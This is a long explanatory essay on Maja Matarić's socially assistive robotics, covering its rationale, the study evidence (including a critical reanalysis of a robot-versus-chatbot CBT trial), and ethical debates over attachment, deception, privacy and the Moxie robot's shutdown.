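# Maja Matarić on socially assistive robots, emotional engagement with machines and the dangers of AI

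## Matarić's career and her case for robots that coach people

Maja Matarić is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC) who helped found socially assistive robotics, the design of robots that help people work towards health, learning or rehabilitation goals through social interaction rather than physical assistance. Born in Belgrade, she moved to the United States in her teens and took a master's degree (1990) and a doctorate (1994) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Her early robots were behaviour-based, meaning that they ran many simple routines at once, each linking sensor readings to an action. One of them, Toto, was the first behaviour-based robot to learn maps as it went, as Wessling recounted in *Maja Matarić’s work with socially assistive robotics earns her the Athena Lecturer* (2024). For her doctorate she got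 20 robots to forage and move in formation by following local rules. She taught at Brandeis University from 1995 and moved to USC in 1997.

Matarić began working on robots that help people around 2000. In *Personalizing Interactions*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, she explained that she had two small children and wanted to do something that mattered outside universities and that a child could understand. In 2016 she co-founded Embodied, which made companion robots, and she was its chief science officer until November 2018, so she has had both a commercial and a scientific stake in the field.

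Matarić has been a visiting researcher at Google and then a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, though accounts differ on which title they give her. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists her as a visitor at Google Brain one day a week from July 2022 to July 2023, then as a principal scientist at Google DeepMind from August 2023, on sabbatical from USC. ACM ByteCast's podcast episode *Maja Matarić* (2025), from August of that year, still describes her as a principal scientist there.

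Matarić and her doctoral student David Feil-Seifer set out the scope of the new field in a 2005 paper, *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics*. Assistive robotics then mostly meant machines that touch people, such as wheelchairs and devices that move a patient's arm. Other researchers were building sociable robots, whose whole aim was a good interaction. The paper placed socially assistive robotics where the two overlap. A socially assistive robot has to form a close and effective interaction with its user, as a sociable robot does, but the purpose of the interaction is "measurable progress" in recovery or learning. Feil-Seifer and Matarić added that a robot may appeal to a user and still achieve nothing measurable in rehabilitation, so by their definition a user's fondness for the robot does not count as success.

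### How a socially assistive robot works

Bandit, the robot that USC's Interaction Lab used for much of its early work, is a humanoid torso on a wheeled base. The torso weighs about 7 kg, stands 40 cm high, and has two jointed arms, movable eyebrows and a mouth that can change expression. The company BlueSky Robotics helped develop it. In *Socially Assistive Robotics for Guiding Motor Task Practice*, Wade, Parnandi and colleagues (2011) had Bandit coach seven people who had suffered strokes three to ten years earlier. Each person used the arm weakened by the stroke to hold a wand with a ring at its tip, and had to guide the ring along a bent wire and back without touching the wire. The rings were 3 to 12 cm across, and there were three wires, each longer and with more right-angle turns than the last.

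The robot must first sense what the user is doing. Here the wire registered each contact electrically, and the system timed the run. The software then estimated progress by comparing those readings with fixed limits. With the widest ring on the easiest wire, a run counted as a success if the patient made no more than two contacts and finished within ten seconds. With the 6 cm ring on the hardest wire, the limits were nine contacts and a minute.

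Bandit kept silent during a run so that the patient could concentrate. Afterwards it reported the number of contacts and the time, feedback that therapists call knowledge of results, and added a scripted phrase of praise such as "Good job!" It nodded as it spoke, and the software set the depth of the nod from the words in the phrase, weighting each word by how positive it was and by its priority. Patients who did well got more praise and more nodding.

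The last step is for the robot to adapt. After two successes Bandit told the patient to take a narrower ring, and after more than three attempts without improvement it went back to a wider one. Wade and colleagues compared this style with two others, one where the patient chose the ring and one where Bandit followed a fixed order. The seven patients showed no significant preference, and they most often picked the fixed order as the style in which the robot seemed most aware of them. So a robot can adapt by a sensible rule without the user noticing.

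Bandit estimated progress in these sessions, but not engagement, which is much harder to measure. In an earlier stroke study, *Socially assistive robotics for post-stroke rehabilitation* (2007), Matarić, Eriksson and colleagues listed facial expression, gesture, tone of voice and body language as the signs a robot should watch for, but they were only beginning to measure interest and frustration. Their robot was a plain wheeled machine with a camera, not Bandit. It received signals from a motion sensor strapped to the patient's weak arm, prompted the patient when the arm had been still for a while, and gave praise when it had moved. One patient, asked to put magazines on a shelf, found that lifting an empty hand also set off the praise, and enjoyed the game. This worked because the robot relied only on the sensor, which measured arm movement, to tell whether the exercise was happening.

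Matarić's group also tried to fit the robot's manner to the person. She told Senior Housing News in *The Future Face Of Senior Fitness* (2010) that a coach may be "pushy or nurturing", at a time when Bandit was leading older people through seated exercises. The researchers gave extroverted stroke patients a robot that challenged them to work harder, and introverted patients one that praised more and challenged less. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, patients exercised for longer with a robot matched to their personality.

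Everything Bandit could say in those years came from a dialogue tree, a branching script for which programmers wrote each line beforehand. If a patient had mentioned that her shoulder ached, Bandit could have answered only if someone had anticipated the remark. Matarić told Wessling that robots everywhere still worked this way in about 2022. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on text, remove that limit because they can hold a conversation without a script. She calls this "an incredible, enabling, fundamental capability".

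In the wire-puzzle sessions, a language model could take over the talk, but counting, timing and choosing the next ring would still require sensors and some model of the patient's progress. Matarić speaks of combining language models with the older methods for working out what each user needs. One drawback is that nobody can read everything a language model might say before a patient hears it, as a therapist could with a dialogue tree. Matarić told Communications of the ACM that it is still hard to keep such agents safe, ethical and protective of privacy.

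### The argument from the care gap

Constraint-induced therapy, a stroke treatment in which the therapist never needs to touch the patient, best illustrates the case for these robots. The patient wears a mitt on the good arm for all fourteen waking hours of the day to force use of the weak one. For up to six of those hours, the patient practises everyday tasks, such as moving pencils from one bin to another or turning the pages of a newspaper, while a therapist watches, encourages and suggests better movements. The treatment works, but it takes a great deal of one therapist's time. Feil-Seifer and Matarić calculated that, with more than 730,000 strokes a year in the United States and six weeks of therapy for each, patients would need over thirty million days of care annually.

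Matarić and colleagues added that patients who stop doing their exercises do so mainly because they lack motivation. If that is right, there are too few people to keep encouraging them hour after hour, and a robot can do that even without useful hands. Such a robot is also safer and cheaper than one that grips a patient's arm.

Matarić extends her reasoning about stroke to autism, dementia, old age and mental health. She argues that in each area, more people need one-to-one support than there are trained people to give it. She discussed this care gap with Nash (2018) in *Socially Assistive Robots with Maja Matarić*. Wessling reports that 400,000 workers had left nursing homes and assisted living since January 2020, while 10,000 people turn 65 every day.

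A phone can send reminders and play recorded praise for far less money, so Matarić still has to show why the coach should have a body. She argues that people change their habits for company rather than for information. "The social component is the only thing that reliably makes people change behavior," she said in a 2017 talk that USC Today reported. That is surely too strong, but her case still holds if company helps a good deal and a physical robot provides more of it than a screen can. She told Medrano in *Futuristic Robot Helpers Can Influence Human Behavior* that there are "literally a gazillion" apps "and almost none are effective", because human brains respond to other physical creatures.

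Matarić has grown more confident over time that a robot's body makes it more effective than a computer. In 2005 she and Feil-Seifer asked whether a computer or a pocket organiser would suffice, and left the question open. Two years later Matarić and colleagues still had "few concrete results" comparing robots with computers. The abstract of her 2017 AAAS talk, *Socially Assistive Robotics*, described the robot's body as central to its effectiveness, and she has since told Communications of the ACM that the evidence is "very clear". Her argument depends on this premise more than on any other, because without it the care gap would justify cheap software rather than robots.

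A robot may also have an advantage over a human helper because people feel less embarrassed in front of a machine and less guilty about asking it for help, according to Medrano's account of Matarić's work. This matters for someone who has to keep practicing a simple task despite failing at it many times in a morning.

For most of the day, most patients' alternative to a robot coach is no coach at all, so Matarić's case does not depend on robots matching a good therapist. She told Wessling that she has never claimed in her work that robots would outdo people, and that nobody would need the robots in a world that properly trained and rewarded people for looking after others.

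### Her rules for design

Matarić says that engineers tend to arrive with a solution and often have not recognised the right problem. She told Communications of the ACM that the hard part of taking a pill is being reminded that you are ill, rather than remembering to take it. Rehabilitation exercises do the same, and they are also boring. A designer who supposes that patients forget their pills may build a robot to remind them, but that would not address any of these difficulties. Her first rule is therefore to find out what the user finds difficult.

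The second is to test where people live and receive care. She told Wessling that her laboratory collects its data "outside of the lab almost exclusively", in family homes, nursing homes and stroke centres. The early stroke work doesn't quite fit that description, because the 2007 sessions took place in USC's rehabilitation research laboratories, and Wade and colleagues accepted only people who could travel to the experiment. Still, her account of what she learned in real settings is believable, partly because it is sometimes unflattering. One elderly participant looked at the robot and asked why it couldn't do as many things as her iPad.

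Matarić believes the robots work only because of personalisation, which means changing what a robot says and does to fit one user's needs, progress and state on the day. A fixed list of steps ignores how the person slept, what else is going on in their life and whether they can face the exercise that morning. Bandit's rule for changing rings was a modest start on personalisation, since it took account of only the last few runs.

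Her remaining rule is that people must be able to afford the robot. She told Communications of the ACM that no suitable platform was on the consumer market, and that investors prefer robots that handle objects in factories. After Bandit, her laboratory moved to smaller robots. It used Kiwi, a tabletop robot made to look like a bird, with autistic children. Blossom began in Guy Hoffman's laboratory at Cornell University. Matarić's group redesigned its structure for 3D printing and published the plans, so a student can build one for about $230 and sew or crochet its outer skin. Low cost also matters to her because companies pay little attention to some of the people the robots could help, such as children with cerebral palsy. Her group's work with these children was promising, but she told Wessling that "it's not quite a market".

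### Does the robot let governments off the hook?

Critics of care technology argue that countries are short of carers because they pay and train them badly, and that a robot that makes the shortage bearable also makes it easier to ignore. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna raised a version of this objection on their podcast with Clara Berridge, who studies elder care at the University of Washington, in *Elders Need Care, Not 'AI' Surveillance* (Bender and Hanna, 2024). They were criticising a company whose remote workers speak to old people through a cartoon dog on a tablet, not Matarić's robots, but much of the discussion applies to care technology in general. Berridge said that ageing is often described as a looming crisis, and technology as a win for the patient, the economy and society at once. She said that this rhetoric is hard to argue with, and that politicians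 have used the alarm about ageing to weaken support for social insurance, which spreads the cost of old age across generations.

Some of this applies to Matarić. A count of how many people turn 65 each day is the sort of figure Berridge has in mind. Feil-Seifer and Matarić (2011), in *Socially Assistive Robotics*, also described their aim as filling "gaps in care" by automating supervision, coaching and companionship, and a finance ministry could read that as an offer to fill those gaps with robots.

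Matarić accepts almost all of the critics' diagnosis. In her remark to Wessling about training and reward, she traces the need for robots to the way societies treat their carers, as the critics do. She disagrees with them about what to do in the meantime, because a patient who needs coaching this year cannot wait for wages to be reformed. That is a fair answer to anyone who would withhold the robot, but it does not address the political half of the objection, that the robot might itself delay the reform. She did not discuss that with Wessling.

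She also concedes more than she needs to. Even a well-paid workforce would struggle to provide a therapist for every stroke patient for six hours a day, and a patient who is ashamed to fumble in front of a carer will still be ashamed if the carer is well trained. If she is right on both points, a robot coach would have some use even in a country that paid its carers properly.

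## Do the robots help? Evidence from homes, clinics and student dormitories

Matarić claims that the robots change what people do, and that embodiment, meaning a physical body in the room rather than a figure on a screen, is part of the reason. Experiments can test both claims. The first has some support, mostly from small studies and mostly for behavior while the robot is still there. The second has less support than she has suggested in public, and the study she described to Communications of the ACM as an example is weak evidence for it.

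### Children with autism

Matarić's laboratory left Kiwi, its tabletop robot bird, for a month at a time in the homes of 17 families in Los Angeles County. The children were 3 to 7 years old and had all been diagnosed with autism, according to USC's Viterbi School of Engineering. In an interview with Armitage (2019), *Countdown to Big Data in Precision Health*, Matarić called the recordings unprecedented but "barely enough", and said her laboratory could not afford to collect more.

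*Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) reports engagement for the seven children whose video and sound were good enough to measure it. They were engaged 65% of the time on average, typically for about 13 seconds at a time, with lapses of about 5 seconds. Engagement showed no significant trend over the month. This is encouraging, since the robot's appeal might have been only novelty, but seven children are too few to rule out a modest decline. The children were engaged about 70% of the time when Kiwi had spoken within the last minute, and less than half the time when it had been silent for longer. The robot's speech may have held their attention, but a child who is busy playing may also give the robot more to respond to.

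A robot that could tell when a child's attention had wandered could try to win it back. In *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions for Children*, Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2020) trained software to label moments in recordings made in family homes as engaged or disengaged. Some models learned from other children's data, and some from an early portion of the same child's data. The models had an AUROC of about 90%, which means that, given a random engaged moment and a random disengaged one, they would rate the engaged one higher about nine times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. That is a good score for home recordings. But the models classified the recordings afterwards, so the study showed that a robot could time its attempts to regain attention, but did not show that such attempts work.

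The title of USC's press release, Dawson's *Socially Assistive Robot Helps Children with Autism Learn* (2020), went further than this result. Recognising that a child is paying attention is not the same as teaching the child something. Clabaugh and colleagues did report that every child improved in the skills practised in the games. But children of that age also learn a good deal in a month without a robot, so a comparison with similar children who did not have Kiwi would be needed to show how much of the improvement was due to the robot.

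Daniel David of Babeș-Bolyai University in Romania and colleagues provided stronger evidence on treatment in two randomised trials, published in Science Robotics in December 2025 and summarised in HealthDay's *Robot Assisted Therapy Beneficial for Children With Autism* (2026). In the first, which included 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years, twelve sessions of robot-assisted therapy in a clinic produced outcomes equivalent to those of conventional treatment. The second included 63 somewhat older children in a real-world setting. Both trials are far larger than the home study, and they make it more credible that therapy with a robot can help. But the first compared robot-assisted therapy with conventional treatment, not with the same programme on a tablet, so it cannot show whether the robot's body matters. Robot therapy that matches conventional treatment would ease the care gap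 only if it took less of a therapist's time.

### Older adults, and what happens when the robot leaves

In one study that Matarić described to Armitage, her laboratory put robots in the homes of elderly people and programmed them to track how long each person sat in a favourite chair. If someone sat too long, the robot encouraged them to get up and walk around, and it performed a little dance if they did. People followed the prompts very well, even over several weeks, but the change in behaviour ended once the researchers took the robot away.

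Matarić gave Armitage no figures, so it is hard to know how large the effect was or how many people it covered. By her account, the robot prompted people to sit less but did not build a habit, and she asked how long a robot would have to stay to change someone's behaviour permanently. This may not matter much if the robot can remain in the house, since a person who sits less while it is there is still better off. It matters more if a clinic lends the device out for six weeks, or if the hope is that robots will help people do more for themselves. The study also doesn't show whether the robot's physical presence made a difference, because the reminders stopped when the robot left. Reminders on a phone might have worked as well, or people might have ignored them.

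Evidence of this kind from private homes is scarce. *Designing Social Robots that Engage Older Adults in Exercise* (2024) reports that researchers had tested most exercise robots for older people only in clinics and laboratories, and that most trials elsewhere were short or took place in nursing homes.

### A robot or a screen

Fasola and Matarić (2013), in *A socially assistive robot exercise coach for the elderly*, compared a physical coach with a similar one on a screen. Thirty-three older adults exercised with one or the other over several sessions. They clearly preferred the physical robot, rating it more enjoyable, more helpful and more socially attractive. By Matarić's own definition, such ratings do not count as success. People may well exercise for longer with a coach they enjoy, but that has to be measured separately.

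Some research elsewhere does measure behaviour. In a comparison of data from earlier experiments, people held an abdominal plank longer with a robot companion than with a virtual one, but no longer than with a human partner. Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, cite experiments in which people complied more readily with a robot in the room than with the same robot on video. Those experiments isolate the effect of physical presence better than most, since the two versions differ in little else.

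Matarić also reviewed the field with Eric Deng and Bilge Mutlu in 2019. They concluded that physical robots outperform virtual agents in many settings, particularly in tasks that depend on a relationship, as Kian, Zong and colleagues (2024) recount in *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*. A body of research therefore supports Matarić's confidence, but much of it concerns engagement, compliance and task performance. She has gone further, telling Communications of the ACM that embodiment is "fundamental to improving both engagement and outcomes", and illustrating this with a study in college dormitories.

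### The dormitory study

That study, by Kian and colleagues, was about cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people practise noticing and changing unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. Therapists set exercises between sessions, which patients often neglect, as stroke patients do with their exercises. The researchers recruited 42 university students, of whom 38 finished. Fourteen did the exercises with Blossom, the laboratory's 3D-printed robot, and 12 with a chatbot running on the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The other 12 typed answers to ordinary CBT worksheets on a web page.

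The students had to do an exercise every day for eight days and could continue for another seven. Both the robot and the chatbot led them through one of two exercises, either questioning a distorted thought or finding ways to cope with a problem. A second model prompt screened each reply for bad advice before the student saw it. The researchers excluded anyone with moderately severe or severe depression.

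They measured distress with the Outcome Questionnaire-45, which has 45 questions about symptoms. A lower score means less distress. They also asked about anxiety before and after each session.

| Group | Students | Average fall in distress, day 1 to day 15 | 95% confidence interval | Required days with a significant fall in anxiety (of 8) | Average optional days used (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
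| Robot | 14 | 8.8 points | 0.4 to 17.5 | 5 | 2.1 |
| Chatbot | 12 | about 1.7 points | −11.3 to 14.6 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Worksheets | 12 | 17.8 points | 8.4 to 29.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The fall was statistically significant in the robot group (t(13) = 2.25, p = 0.042) and in the worksheet group (t(10) = 4.05, p = 0.002), but not in the chatbot group. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large arising by chance if there were no real change. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so the robot result is only just significant.

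Matarić told Communications of the ACM that "only the students who used the robot measurably reduced their psychiatric distress." She was comparing the robot with the chatbot, and of those two groups, only the robot group improved significantly. But she did not mention the students who used worksheets, who improved about twice as much as the robot group with no robot, language model or person to talk to. This result would be strange if a body were fundamental to outcomes. In the paper, Kian and colleagues call the worksheets' success a paradox and ask readers to treat the findings with caution.

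The optional week is also awkward for Matarić, because her case for robots rests largely on motivation. Students with the chatbot used it on more days that week than students with the robot used theirs. The differences between the groups were not significant, so they don't show that the chatbot was more motivating, but they don't suggest that the robot was either. Students did tell interviewers that seeing Blossom on the desk reminded them to do the exercises.

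### Comparing the robot with the chatbot

A significant fall in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. In an invented example, distress falls by 4 points in a robot group and by 2 points in a chatbot group, each with a standard error of 1.8. The standard error is roughly how much the average would vary by chance from one sample of students to the next, and a change is usually significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The robot group's fall is significant because it is 2.2 times its standard error, while the chatbot group's is only 1.1 times.

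The robot's average was 2 points better than the chatbot's, but that difference is far from statistically significant. Each average has a standard error of 1.8, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of 1.8² + 1.8², or about 2.5. The difference is only 0.8 times that. The data are consistent with the robot being anywhere from 3 points worse than the chatbot to 7 points better.

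Kian and colleagues tested whether distress fell within each group, but not whether it fell more in one group than in another. Their figures allow a rough check. Distress fell by 8.8 points in the robot group, with a standard error of about 3.9, and by 1.7 points in the chatbot group, with a standard error of about 5.9. The difference is about 7 points, with a standard error of about 7, so the evidence that the robot helped more is no stronger than in the invented case. Distress fell 9 points more in the worksheet group than in the robot group, but that difference is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could also be due to chance. Only the difference between the worksheet and chatbot groups is more than twice its standard error, and the chatbot students had less room to improve because they began with the lowest average distress.

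Counting the days on which anxiety fell significantly has the same flaw. The students who used the robot were also significantly more anxious before the first session than those who used the chatbot, averaging 66.4 against 46.8. Several said in interviews that they had been nervous about using the robot. Kian and colleagues acknowledge that Blossom may have raised the anxiety that the sessions then relieved.

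They also ran a better analysis, using a statistical model that accounted for how anxious each student was before each session. In that model, students ended a session about 6.3 points less anxious with the robot than with worksheets, and about 6.7 points less anxious with the chatbot, and both differences were significant. Talking to a language model seems to have calmed students more than filling in worksheets did, especially those who were more anxious to begin with, but the robot and the chatbot had almost the same effect.

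A separate analysis did find a difference between the robot and the chatbot. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) studied transcripts from 14 robot users and 12 chatbot users, apparently the same students as before. Four trained undergraduates coded each reply for how engaged it was and how much it revealed. The share of replies that disclosed opinions, judgments or emotions in depth rose from 27% on the first day to 42% on the last with the robot, but fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot. Active engagement rose from 84% to 90% with the robot and fell from 79% to 69% with the chatbot. This time the researchers tested whether the two groups changed differently, and found that they did on both in-depth disclosure (p = 0.01) and engagement (p = 0.03). They found no such difference in disclosure of plain facts.

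This is the laboratory's best evidence that students respond differently to the robot, and it fits the interviews, in which one chatbot user said, "There is nobody there." But it is evidence about conversation, and the students who used worksheets lowered their distress without conversation. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the robot's body, because Blossom spoke its replies aloud while the chatbot only displayed text. The voice might explain some or all of the difference. Kian and colleagues recognised this problem in the dormitory study and suggested adding a chatbot that speaks, or a character on a screen.

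### The six-week trial

The US National Institute of Mental Health is funding a larger project led by Matarić. NIH's *Personalized AI-Driven Models for Supporting User Engagement and Adherence in Health Interventions* (2024) describes a plan to give 120 anxious students a robot for six weeks of daily CBT exercises. One experiment would compare 30 students whose robot adapted to their face and voice with 30 whose robot did not adapt. The other would compare 30 students whose robot adapted to their stated preferences with 30 whose robot did not.

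The trial's registration, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, now gives a target of 140 students, randomly assigned to three groups. Two groups each get a different kind of personalisation and the third gets none. The main measures include how many words students speak, how long sessions last, how many days students do the exercises, and distress on the same questionnaire as in the dormitories. This should be a fair test of Matarić's belief that personalisation is why the robots work. It can't test embodiment, since every student gets a robot. It is also unlikely to show whether benefits outlast the robot, because distress is last measured in the sixth week, when students' time with it ends.

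The first student was due to enrol on 30 March 2026, and in May the registration listed the trial as recruiting. In June, Ignatova (2026), in *[UG/MS/PhD] Advance Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Tools*, was still asking for volunteers for the six-week study. The trial is expected to finish in August 2028, and the team had published only preparatory work by late 2026.

In that work, reported in September 2026, Kian, Ignatova and colleagues had 103 students with at least mild anxiety do three exercises with Blossom and a laptop in a single laboratory session. Stress, anxiety and negative feelings all fell considerably. The study had no control group, and the researchers note that the passage of time, repeated questionnaires or growing comfort with the room could have produced the same falls. They present the result as promising rather than as evidence of "clinical efficacy or a distinct embodiment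 effect".

Four more students took the robot home for six weeks. All four finished, and all ran into faults, such as sessions that failed to save or a robot that would not connect. One often looked at the laptop while typing and was unsure whether they were talking to Blossom or the website. Kian, Ignatova and colleagues have since added speech input and recommend that future controlled studies compare the full system with the website alone.

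## Trust, attachment and isolation: the ethics of emotional engagement

Socially assistive robots depend on people's readiness to treat a machine as a social being. Matarić told Communications of the ACM that people "agentify" machines, or ascribe agency to them, now that machines talk like humans. She wants her robots to produce emotional engagement, meaning feelings of interest, warmth or attachment towards the machine, because a patient who likes the robot coach may keep exercising. But many users are small children, ill or old, and they may have the most difficulty judging what the machine is and coping with losing it.

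### The risks Feil-Seifer and Matarić named in 2011

Matarić saw much of this early. In *Ethical Principles for Socially Assistive Robotics*, Feil-Seifer and Matarić (2011) examined the robots using four principles from medical ethics: beneficence (acting for the patient's good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy (the patient's right to make informed choices about their own care) and justice (fairness in who gets treatment and who bears its burdens). They considered the robots from the points of view of the user, the caregiver and the user's peers.

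A robot that never pushes or lifts anyone is unlikely to injure them, so most of the harms they discussed were not physical. They thought the most prominent were attachment to the robot, deception about what it can do, and changes in how the user gets on with other people.

They wanted users to enjoy the robot, but pointed out that it may later break down, stop helping, or be taken away when therapy ends. A user who has grown attached may then feel distress and lose some of the therapy's benefits. This can happen at any age, even to people who know why the robot is gone, though it is likely to be worse for those who can't understand the reason. In their own experiments, elderly people and people with Alzheimer's disease missed the robots after researchers removed them.

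Feil-Seifer and Matarić took a strict view of deception. People quickly form an idea of how a robot works, and the idea is often wrong because they base it on what they know best, other people. A carer can encourage the mistake by calling the robot "he" or "she", and a robot in a lab coat and stethoscope may seem medically competent when it isn't. Some designers exploit these impressions for the sake of the therapy, and others create them unintentionally. In both cases, Feil-Seifer and Matarić wrote, "if such perceptions are incorrect, the user is deceived." Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos, in *Roboethics*, their introduction to the journal issue that carried the paper, held that the people who make robots are morally responsible for what the machines do. On that view, designers are responsible even for false impressions they didn't intend.

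The four principles suggest duties, some of which conflict. Non-maleficence is a reason for anyone who lends out a robot to plan how they will take it back, and autonomy is a reason to explain what the robot can't do. But a patient may keep exercising for five weeks because she is fond of the robot, and that fondness will hurt her when it is taken away in the sixth. The principles don't settle how much of that hurt is worth accepting.

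### Trust and privacy

Matarić worries more about what roboticists will do with people's trust than about whether people will trust robots. She told Wessling that it is "not that hard to get people to trust machines", which "could be potentially dangerous", and that people already give machines their data constantly. A robot should therefore have to keep its user's trust by being useful, by which she means improving the person's health, well-being or education.

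This standard is sensible but covers only part of the danger, because an operator can misuse what a user tells a robot even when the robot does the user good. In the dormitory study by Matarić's laboratory, students confided more in Blossom, the 3D-printed robot, on the last day than on the first. That may be good for therapy, but it also leaves more sensitive records. The students' words went to a language model owned by another company, OpenAI. Matarić counts privacy among the hard problems remaining, but she did not say in either interview what a robot should record, how long to keep the records or who may see them.

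### Is a caring robot a deception?

Some critics object to the robots even if their makers protect users' data well. In *In the hands of machines?* (2006), Robert and Linda Sparrow argued that robots cannot meet old people's social and emotional needs, and that replacing real company with imitations is both misguided and unethical. They reasoned that people want someone to care about them, which a convincing impression of care does not provide. The sociologist Sherry Turkle made a similar case in her 2011 book *Alone Together*, describing an old woman, unhappy about her son, who comforted herself by stroking and soothing Paro, a robot seal. Paro understood nothing about sons or unhappiness, and Turkle held that simulated feeling is not real feeling, even when it comforts people.

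The argument can be set out in steps:

1. A robot that praises, encourages and consoles leads its user to believe, at some level, that it cares about them.
2. That belief is false.
3. The user benefits because of the belief.
4. It is wrong to help vulnerable people by means of a false belief that someone cares about them.
5. So it is wrong to give vulnerable people robots of this kind.

Nobody in this dispute denies that the belief is false, but whether robots deceive people into it depends partly on what counts as deception. The computer scientists Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) think a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it. They contrast their view with that of Sorell and Draper, who think a robot deceives only if its design misleads people into taking it for a real human or animal. Matarić's early stroke robot, a plain wheeled machine, clearly wouldn't be deceptive by that definition.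 The patient who made a game of tricking it into praise plainly didn't mistake it for a person or animal. But Matarić can't rely on the narrow definition, because she and Feil-Seifer adopted something close to the broad one in 2011.

The third premise is weak when the robot is a coach. A stroke patient who practises with her weak arm for an hour benefits from the practice whatever she believes about the robot. In the dormitory study, the students who used worksheets became less distressed, and presumably none of them thought the worksheets cared about them. The premise is more plausible for a robot used only for companionship. Matarić's original definition excludes such robots because it requires measurable progress towards a goal, although the 2011 paper lists companionship among the things to automate.

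A critic could repair the argument by dropping the word "belief". Matarić argues that the coach should have a body because human brains respond to other physical creatures, and people can't simply switch that response off. A user may know that the robot feels nothing and still find it hard to disappoint. Explaining what the robot is would correct a false belief, but it might do little to reduce this reluctance. The charge is then closer to manipulation, and it is much less serious if the user agreed to the arrangement and wants the result, as when people hire personal trainers partly because they find it hard to let them down.

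Matarić's position conflicts most clearly with the fourth premise. She did not answer the Sparrows in either interview, but her standard of real benefit, together with the care gap, implies that a helpful robot is justified when the alternative is nobody. This is a strong reply, because a patient who has no coach does not lose genuine care by getting an artificial one. But under the principles she adopted in 2011, autonomy counts separately from beneficence, so benefit is not enough. A doctor who gets good results by misleading patients still wrongs them. Her justification therefore requires a good outcome and the user's informed agreement, which adults who understand the machine can give.

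### Users who cannot understand what the robot is

A person with advanced dementia may be unable to agree in this sense. One professional interviewed for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* had seen older people with dementia mistake robots shaped like pets or babies for real ones, and wondered whether that was deception. A doctor in the same study said, "By using robots [I feel] I somehow deceive humans." Such a false belief can also do practical harm. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* gives the example of a user who thinks the robot has emotions and puts its well-being before their own or other people's.

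In her reply, Matarić does not say what to do for these users. A daughter can consent on her mother's behalf, as she might for other treatment, but her mother is still mistaken. The test of usefulness is also harder to apply, because the person whose trust the robot has to earn may be unable to tell whether it is helping.

One defensible position is to judge by the person's welfare and tolerate some false beliefs. Many carers already do this when they decide not to tell a widow with dementia, yet again, that her husband is dead. A designer who accepts this should still avoid making the robot more lifelike than the therapy requires. Kiwi, which looks like a toy bird, and Blossom, which has a crocheted cover, seem reasonable choices by that standard. Even so, a three-year-old with autism may not understand that Kiwi has no feelings.

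### Moxie

Children's attachment to Moxie, a small blue robot with an expressive face, became a public issue in December 2024. Moxie was the main product of Embodied, which Matarić had founded with Paolo Pirjanian, its chief executive and, according to her CV, a postdoctoral researcher she supervised in 1999. Embodied designed the robot to promote children's social, emotional and cognitive development through play, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*. Pirjanian told Fortune (2021) that the company began with children because it could have the most impact there. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* described Moxie as made specifically with autistic children in mind.

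Moxie held open-ended conversations using a language model on remote servers, so it depended on a solvent company to keep them running. Embodied, its maker, announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. Latin Times (2024) reported that the $799 robots would stop working "within days" and that only customers who had bought one in the previous 30 days would get refunds.

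Parents then had to explain to their children why "a beloved companion is, essentially, dying", as Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) put it. Some posted videos of children in tears. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* reported complaints from customers and predicted that children across the country would spend days or weeks saying goodbye. These accounts don't show how many children were badly upset, or for how long, but Feil-Seifer and Matarić had warned of this kind of distress. Their examples of how a user might lose a robot did not include the maker running out of money, which is worse in one respect because it can take away every robot at once, even those that work well.

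Former Embodied engineers then made OpenMoxie, a free program that lets an owner run a substitute server on a home computer. It helped families who had the skill to set it up, though Moxie still relied on an outside provider's language model for conversation.

Matarić's post as chief science officer ended well before Moxie went on sale in 2020. Her CV, dated January 2025, still lists her as a co-founder from "2016-present", but includes no later post at the company among her professional appointments. Nothing in the coverage suggests she was responsible for Moxie's finances or its dependence on servers. She does not appear to have commented publicly on the closure. When she complained to Communications of the ACM that the consumer market had no affordable, safe and accessible platform, she did not mention Moxie.

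Her laboratory publishes its designs, so anyone can build or repair a Blossom, whatever happens to USC. This is a partial safeguard, because the Blossoms in the dormitories used OpenAI's model to talk and could no longer have conversed if OpenAI had withdrawn it. Before lending such a robot to a child, a clinic should know what will still work if a supplier disappears.

### Do machines leave people more isolated?

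Matarić also worries that intelligent agents could deepen the isolation of people who are already vulnerable, because, as she told Communications of the ACM, "they'll be told to just rely on their agent". She wants agents to connect people with one another instead, in what she calls "human-human-agent" interaction. Nash published his 2018 interview with her alongside a video of one example, a robot acting as a "social bridge" between an autistic child and another child. One of her doctoral students finished a dissertation in 2023 on how robots can facilitate social support in groups. In the dormitory study, though, each student talked to the robot alone.

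Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, put the loss of human contact first among six concerns about robots in elder care. They cited a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago, in which lonelier people were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease, and a study of 2,513 Japanese-American men that linked a decline in social engagement from middle to late life with dementia. These are correlations, and people in the early stages of dementia may withdraw from others before they are diagnosed, but isolation is bad for people whether or not it contributes to dementia.

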